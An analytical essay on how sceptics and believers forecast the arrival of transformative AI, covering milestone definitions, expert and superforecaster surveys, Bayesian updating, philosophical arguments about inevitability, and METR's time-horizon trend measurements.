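# When Transformative AI Will Arrive: How Sceptics and Believers Weigh the Same Evidence

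## What is being forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody can prove when it will arrive, or whether it will. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters still put dates and probabilities on it, and their dates are decades apart. Believers think it will probably arrive within about fifteen years. Sceptics think that is unlikely, or that nobody can forecast the date at all. Neither label implies anything about a person's motives.

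Sceptics and believers look at much the same benchmarks, surveys and company announcements. Some of their disagreement disappears once we account for the definition each forecaster used, but much of it remains.

### The milestones

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by comparing its effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that later modellers often use something measurable instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. (Language models drafted most of the prose of their review, which RAND published, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a different milestone, means AI that matches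 or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. The term describes what a machine can do, regardless of how society uses it.

AGI has no agreed test, and on a loose enough reading it has already arrived. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes alongside the company's launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that day that the model qualified, saying "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's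 AGI Eras Tour*).

Even forecasters who share a precise definition of an ability may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. The delays between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delays may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

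A narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, has become important because it might make the others arrive sooner. It is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts this milestone for the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development. It pairs the milestone with a much broader one, "top-expert-dominating AI" or TED-AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. A superhuman AI researcher might exist for some time before anything deserved the name transformative AI, though forecasters disagree about how long.

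### A timeline is a distribution over dates

Among AI forecasters, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a named milestone is reached. "AGI in 2050" usually refers to the median of that distribution, meaning the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2050. Two people with the same median can still disagree about the chance of arrival before 2030. If one puts it at 2% and the other at 20%, they have good reason to prepare differently.

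The largest regular source of such distributions is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which tracks what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI. It also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI, on a definition set out below, would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047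 on the same condition.

It is easy to misread the figure of 2050, because it holds only on the supposition that AGI comes this century. Putting back the one chance in five that it does not gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year at which arrival becomes as likely as not then slips to the late 2050s. (This is rough arithmetic. It multiplies the medians of two separate answers, and no single panelist need hold that combination.)

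The same panelists answered a question closer to transformative AI, using the writer Nate Silver's scale of technologies' impact on society. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, or 35% combined. Superforecasters gave a combined chance of about 32%. The experts' 35% is well above the roughly 20% that their AGI answers imply for 2039. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the two answers can be consistent, since AI could remake an economy and still fail a strict AGI test in some occupations.

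### The present spread

People who build AI, or who model its progress closely, forecast much earlier dates. In November 2026, all the contributors to the AI Futures Project's update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the revision was a report by the evaluation group METR on how fast the AI company Anthropic is now progressing. Lifland and colleagues also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

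Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, which *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts at roughly 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In April that year he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so it is unclear exactly how his forecast changed.

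Shane Legg sets a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

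| Forecaster and date | Milestone and definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, same survey | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
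| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, same update | TED-AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, interview with Hannah Fry (The Decoder) | Minimal AGI: handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
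| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028–2029 |

### How much the definitions explain

Legg gives two dates from the same evidence, three to six years apart, depending on which kind of AGI he means. LEAP's definition pushes its dates later because the system must be on sale, keep its running costs within the limit, and meet the standard in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation where systems fall short could therefore delay the date for years. Forecasts on online platforms tend to be earlier. The median forecast for AGI on one of them, Metaculus, was about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues caution that a platform has to pick concrete, checkable criteria, which tend to be easier to meet.

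The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the alternatives are logically close. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap looks at least partly like an effect of phrasing, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that beat people at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as allowing for economic deployment as well as capability, and respondents may have understood the question that way.

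Two other answers from that survey are even harder to reconcile. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median respondent gave a 25% chance of reaching the broad milestone by the early 2030s, while the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. The broad milestone includes AI research, so AI cannot be less likely to do that job than to reach the milestone. The medians may come from different respondents, which would weaken the contradiction, but they are still poor grounds for treating any date from the survey as a settled belief that respondents held before they were asked.

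Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however, and they make the widest gap harder to explain. TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything, while LEAP's AGI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional, and on only 90% of tasks. On ability alone TED-AI should come later, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP panel gives its AGI roughly 20% by 2039. LEAP's conditions on cost and commercial availability explain a little of the difference, as does the half-year of progress between the two forecasts, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a decade. Definitions also fail to explain the gap between Hassabis and Legg. Hassabis's definition resembles Legg's full AGI, which Legg's figures put in the early 2030s, but Hassabis expects it by about 2029. Sarma and colleagues conclude more generally that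 people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree sharply even when the definition is fixed.

LEAP will settle its AGI question by polling its panelists rather than running a test, and the answer is "yes" if more than half agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need for a perfect benchmark, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction about other people's judgement, and Brockman's announcement suggests there may be little agreement when the time comes. The institute plans survey waves only through 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2047. The main text of its write-up sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets it higher, at top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

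Critics had already criticised the wording of the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025. That survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle roughly half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less had no option to choose. One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" was meant to cover slower progress too, but agreed that the published results should include that qualifier.

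The other complaint was about arithmetic, and it led to a larger correction. The survey had asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario. The institute then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, which confused a predicted vote share with a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure of the victory. Similarly, two panelists may both answer 30% even if one is almost certain of that share and the other is barely confident in it. By December 2025 the institute had rewritten the claim to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will call the rapid scenario the closest match. The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a stated event.

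### Probability for an event that happens once

We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by counting how often the predicted events occur. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. Forecasts of transformative AI cannot be checked this way, because it will arrive once or not at all. The agricultural and industrial revolutions provide only two cases for comparison, and neither was about machines that think. Sarma and colleagues observe that no expert can have a track record at predicting AGI in particular. People can score forecasts of smaller events along the way, but applying the results to transformative AI is a matter of judgement.

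A figure such as 35% therefore expresses a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which its holder would think a bet fair. Degrees of belief are personal, but they are not arbitrary, because the laws of probability limit how a person may change them when evidence comes in. The limit is Bayes's rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

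The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

One reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will exist by 2040, and another thinks the chance is 2%. Both agree that if AGI is coming by then, there is a 60% chance that next year an AI system will run a firm's accounts for months without help, and that otherwise the chance is 20%. If this happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 (60 divided by 20), so each reader's odds triple. The first reader's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43% (0.75 divided by 1.75). The second reader's odds rise from about 0.02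 to about 0.06, a probability of just under 6%.

Both readers followed the rule and tripled their odds, but one moved by 23 percentage points and the other by about 4. The difference comes entirely from their priors, though someone who looked only at the percentages might think the second reader had ignored the evidence.

The same rule lowers the estimate if the year passes and no such system appears. The likelihood ratio is then 40 divided by 80, or one half, and the first reader should drop from 20% to about 11%. A reader with a low prior can still change their mind if evidence keeps coming. Four results as strong as the first, each independent of the others, would take the second reader from 2% to about 62%. To get from 2% to 43% in a single step, that reader would need evidence about 37 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

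## Can something be inevitable if nobody can foresee how it will happen?

In January 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, published an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. He lists it in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". By the Singularity he meant the point at which technology produces minds that surpass ours, after which we can no longer imagine what happens. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the piece was the first published statement that the Singularity was inevitable. Vinge thought we could be surer of the event than of the technical process that would bring it about, which he wrote "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

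People can reasonably be surer of an outcome than of its cause. A life insurer can be almost certain that a customer aged 60 will die within 60 years without knowing how. But insurers have seen that outcome in every earlier generation. Nobody has yet seen a civilisation build a machine that surpasses it, so Vinge's confidence has to rest on an argument.

### Four claims behind one word

People who call advanced AI inevitable can mean at least four things. The weakest is that it is possible in principle, because no law of nature forbids it. A second is that it is likely eventually, if civilisation lasts long enough, and a third is that it is likely by a particular date. The strongest is that it will come whatever people choose to do.

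A forecast for a particular date includes a guess about people's choices. Someone could give transformative AI a 90% chance by 2040 because they expect governments to leave developers alone, and still think that governments could stop it. The claim that transformative AI is inevitable requires a probability close to 100% under every policy people might adopt. The AI Futures Project makes a much weaker claim when it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

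Simple arithmetic shows how little "likely eventually" implies about dates. Suppose that in every year before AI arrives there is the same chance, *h*, that it will arrive that year. The chance that it fails to arrive in one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it fails *T* years in a row is 1 − *h* raised to the power *T*. So:

*P(arrival by year T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T*

| Chance each year (*h*) | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
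|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Three people who held these three views could all call AI inevitable, yet one would give it a 1% chance this decade and another 65%. In *On Inevitability*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) also argues, without the mathematics, that the word is misleading because it covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen over that long a period. He suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where *n* is a number of years, so that the speaker has to commit to a timeframe.

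Real forecasts can look a lot like this formula. A constant yearly chance of about 2.2% would produce the LEAP experts' 80% for AGI before 2100. It would also give about 25% by 2039, 41% by 2050 and 57% by 2065, close to the 20%, 40% and 60% that their answers imply. So the experts' medians resemble the forecast of someone who gave AGI about the same chance of arriving each year until it did.

Transformative AI is not guaranteed to be likely even eventually, because the yearly chance of it arriving might fall. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance never rises above about 18%. A permanent ban, a lasting collapse of industry, or a research field running out of ideas could have this effect.

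### The case, premise by premise

Vinge (1993) made a fuller case ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper: the steady acceleration of technology, an "intelligence explosion" in which clever machines design cleverer ones, and people's desire for an advantage over their competitors.

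The philosopher David Chalmers turned this kind of reasoning into an argument with numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where someone could object. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades after that, and superintelligence within decades after that. He defines superintelligence as something at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters".

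The case for human-level AI starts from the fact that brains exist. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. He argues that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

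Some philosophers have rejected each of these steps. Roger Penrose argued that no computation can reproduce human thought, and John Searle that a simulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers replies to Penrose that the argument doesn't require the machine to be a conventional computer. He replies to Searle that we can measure intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines that behaved superintelligently would change the world whether or not they were conscious. Behaviour is enough for a forecast of transformative AI. Chalmers also mentions that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for us to repeat, a possibility that is harder to dismiss. The existence of brains is strong evidence that AI is possible in principle, but we can't infer from it how long human engineers would need.

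Another argument for inevitability is that there are several possible routes. Vinge lists four: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Chalmers adds brain simulation, artificial evolution and machine learning, along with direct programming, which he doubts will work. Having several routes makes success much more likely if they can fail independently. Four independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all depend on solving the same problem, the chance stays at 30%. Vinge acknowledged that three of his four routes depended largely on better hardware. He also acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most people think, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

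Competition is supposed to ensure that somebody keeps trying. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He thought that even governments in deadly fear of it would keep working towards it, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Chalmers heard similar reasoning from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, since doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Competition explains why people would keep looking for a way to build such AI, but it does not guarantee that they will find one.

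The step from human-level AI to superintelligence relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, all the generations together add only about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. A sceptic who shows that there will be no intelligence explosion has not ruled out transformative AI, because human-level AI in large numbers might be enough to transform an economy.

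Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. If the term covered anything that stops superintelligence, his claim would be trivially true. Under his narrower definition, a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban would be a defeater, while diminishing returns would count against his premises. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, with people or machines choosing not to go on.

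Chalmers's argument is therefore poor support for the strong inevitability claim, because his conclusion depends on the very choices that are irrelevant under that claim. In 2010 he also put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These views are consistent only if human-level AI can be likely eventually without being likely soon.

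Vinge hedged too. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he described an alternative called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In that future, nobody learns how to write the software, large automation projects fail spectacularly, demand for faster chips dries up, and the Singularity still hasn't arrived by 2040.

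### Forecasting a discovery nobody has made

Vinge's original claim still faces an objection from the philosophy of science. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it partly depends on the growth of knowledge, which no rational method can predict. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the crucial step in his argument, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. The commentator Samuel Brittan wrote in 2005 that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

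If Brittan is right, no timeline is worth much. But a forecaster who says "by 2040 a machine will do most office work as well as skilled people" predicts a level of performance without saying how it will be reached. People have made good predictions of this sort. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions those who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. Its main objection is that Popper has simply defined future knowledge as knowledge we do not have yet. That definition implies that we lack the knowledge now, but not that every prediction about what people will later know must fail. Even if Popper's argument worked, it would show only that we cannot know every important development in advance, and we might still know some of them.

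Popper's point still has some force. A forecast of performance assumes that the necessary discoveries will be made in time, usually because earlier ones came at a certain rate. That rate is evidence, but it can mislead. Television is also a favourable example, since people tend to forget similar predictions that failed. These problems weaken the strong claim of inevitability most, because it requires the discoveries to be nearly certain. A forecast that spreads probability over many years can allow for discoveries that come late or never.

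The same uncertainty also limits what sceptics can claim. If nobody can anticipate the missing idea, nobody can rule out that someone will have it next year. Popper's argument would support a sceptic who thinks the date cannot be forecast, but not one who is confident that AI will not arrive within fifteen years.

Many sceptics argue that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) will never become AGI, which they think needs a new paradigm that is still a long way off. In his 2026 post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the technique of training networks with many layers. He says that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGIs may still fall within deep learning, and that Gary Marcus, another critic, expects them to combine deep learning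 with other ideas. A "new paradigm" could therefore share basic techniques with today's language models and make use of much of the existing work.

If AGI needs a new paradigm, it could still be near or far, depending on how many discoveries are missing and how often researchers make them. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of making one discovery of the necessary size. If AGI needs one, the chance of getting it within fifteen years is 79%. If it needs two, the chance is 45%, and if it needs five, it is about 1%.

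The 10% is an invented figure, and a sceptic can reasonably say that the real one is unknown. Much of the case for early dates comes from the recent success of language models. If those models stalled, their past rate of improvement would be little help in predicting how soon something else could replace them. A believer might reply that the companies would then use their researchers and computers to look for a replacement, which would raise the yearly chance. Both arguments seem fair, but we can't estimate that chance from either.

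### Is the disagreement really philosophical?

Fisher and Severini think disputes like these are less about technology than about people's ideas of history. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-term technology forecasts but expect slower growth or use a different model. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

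Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked at Google, is their leading example of a strong transformationalist. He thinks individual technologies level off but each gives way to a faster one, so progress as a whole grows exponentially. Critics, notably Theodore Modis, reply that the overall curve will level off too. Kurzweil traces the exponential pattern from the Big Bang through the origins of life and brains to a Singularity in the mid-2040s, after which he expects intelligence to spread through the universe. He calls the Singularity our "destiny" and the spread of order the "purpose" of technological change.

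This is the sort of theory Popper had in mind, a law of history that fixes the future. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks has accused Kurzweil of proposing such a law. Borretti adds that the trends people cite as evidence that superintelligence is destined would fit other futures equally well, such as one in which people upload their own minds. These futures exclude one another, so the trends cannot make all of them inevitable. Some critics also regard Kurzweil's argument as religious. A forecaster can still point out that computers have improved quickly for a long time without claiming that any future is destined.

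Nick Bostrom, formerly head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered superintelligence likely if it was technically feasible and current trends continued. In 2014 he used surveys of experts to estimate when it would arrive. Fisher and Severini suspect that the old belief returned through these surveys. In the more recent of them, only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. Fisher and Severini's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies less well to the LEAP panel, whose superforecasters were no more doubtful about AGI this century than its experts.

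According to Fisher and Severini, anyone with a view about AI's future has to answer three questions. Can non-biological intelligence exist, and could we recognise it? How far ahead is it sensible to predict technology? Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stagnate? They say the available answers are "not liable to scientific proof".

Much of the question about non-biological intelligence, which looks the most philosophical, disappears once we define the milestone by what a machine can do. We can find out whether a system can keep a firm's accounts for a year, even if we never settle whether it really understands accounting.

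How far ahead to forecast is partly a matter of judgement. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects. But Fisher and Severini had in mind theories that cover all of human history or more. A forecast for 2027 doesn't need such a theory, and we will soon be able to check whether it was right.

They describe innovation as a race between bottlenecks and new ideas. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates, and if ideas do, it accelerates. Their evidence for stagnation is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggested that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep up the same pace of progress. Computing capacity for AI is doubling every seven months, according to data from the research group Epoch AI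 cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). If computers can do the work of researchers, research effort could grow far faster than Bloom's figures require. If they can do only part of it, the remaining human part becomes the bottleneck. How much of the work computers can do is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change people's minds about the main dispute, and it is largely an empirical question.

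Podcast host Rob Wiblin counts the gap between clean, well-specified tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Experiments that try to measure it include simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The experiments are odd, and people will argue about what they mean, but the results should shift the views of both sceptics and believers at least a little.

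Fisher and Severini are right that no measurement can prove transformative AI inevitable, and that technical experts have no special authority over theories of history. But they conclude too quickly that the question is therefore not technical. Most claims about the future cannot be proved, yet evidence still makes them more or less likely. Philosophical differences probably explain much of the disagreement over the strong inevitability claim, but less of the disagreement over whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

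### Whether people could stop it, and what believing does

Borretti argues against the strong claim as applied to artificial superintelligence within a decade or so. His best evidence is how few organisations are involved. By his count there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and a small group of specialists circulates among the leading labs. Only the United States and China are competing. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. A technology that needs enormous, conspicuous investment should be easier to stop than one a lone genius could build in a basement.

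He also answers the usual arguments for inevitability. One is that superintelligence is too valuable for anyone to leave alone. He replies that rich countries already obstruct valuable things, including nuclear power and new housing. Another is that China will build it if the West does not, but he thinks China's leaders can understand the dangers as well as anyone and that both sides have an interest in an agreement.

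These are good reasons to think people could stop superintelligence, but weaker reasons to think they will. Borretti exaggerates when he says nuclear power is effectively illegal everywhere, since France and China both rely on many reactors. An agreement with China requires both governments to see the danger as he does and to trust each other to comply, which is what Vinge and the West Point cadets doubted. The concentration may not last if costs fall and methods spread. Transformative AI also requires less capability than superintelligence, so a treaty against superintelligence might still allow systems that could remake the economy.

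Still, the strong claim holds only if every possible policy would fail. If the yearly chance of AGI were 2% under present policies, 4% in an all-out race and 0.5% under a strict international moratorium, the chance within ten years would be about 18%, 34% and 5% respectively. To defend the strong claim, a believer would have to show that a moratorium would have almost no effect, or that no government could ever impose one. Vinge did not go quite so far. In a 1995 interview in *Wired*, which Elon University excerpts, he described human intervention as "a weaker and weaker constraint" on technology, which implies that it still had some effect. In 1993 he had also allowed that people could influence the form the Singularity took, if not whether it came.

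Belief in inevitability can change these chances. Fisher and Severini point out that a government or company that thinks AGI is coming anyway has a strong incentive to build it first. It spends more, its rivals see this and do the same, and the date moves closer. If AGI becomes inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Borretti sees the same reasoning among AI executives, national security officials and safety researchers. In his view, the safety researchers look for ways to make superintelligence go well and hardly consider preventing it.

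A self-fulfilling belief can be true, so this does not show that believers have the date wrong. It does undermine the claim that AI will come whatever people do, because here its arrival depends on people acting on their beliefs. Belief can lead people to fund a more thorough search, but it cannot produce a discovery that physics or human ability rules out.

Borretti also warns that fixing a probability at 100% distorts a person's thinking. A probability of 100% is infinite odds, and under Bayes's rule, multiplying infinite odds by any likelihood ratio above zero leaves them infinite. Someone at 100% therefore can't learn from a stalled research programme or a successful treaty, as someone at 99% still could.

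Forecasters who treat investment as evidence have a related problem. When a company spends a hundred billion dollars on computers, early arrival becomes more likely because the computers are useful. Forecasters can also count the spending as a sign that well-informed people expect success, but only if the company had its own reasons to spend. If it and its competitors were copying one another, a great deal of spending may reflect very little evidence.

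## What makes an extrapolated trend evidence

Forecasters who expect advanced AI within a few years usually reach their dates by extending a trend. Such an extrapolation has four parts: a measure of what AI can do, a curve fitted to past data, a reason to expect the curve to continue, and a level on the measure that counts as reaching the milestone. A curve can fit the past perfectly and still give a worthless date if any of the other three parts is wrong.

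A child may grow about 6 centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten, in nearly a straight line. A ten-year-old who is 138 cm tall and kept growing at that rate would be over three metres tall at 40. The measurements are excellent and the line fits them well, but nobody believes the forecast, because everyone has seen other people stop growing. We can't check AI forecasts against experience in this way, since nobody has seen AI progress run its full course.

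### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend, from the evaluation group METR, is in the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

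*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more able model has a higher α, and a larger β means the odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, meaning it has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and its odds of success halve each time the tasks double in length. Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap can be wider for real models. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%.

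The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

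### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's original results, from March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (reusing the old readings for models before 2023) |
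| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but some of the faster growth in the right-hand column comes from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

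Models then began to exceed the range of the enlarged task set too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

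On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to ...". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

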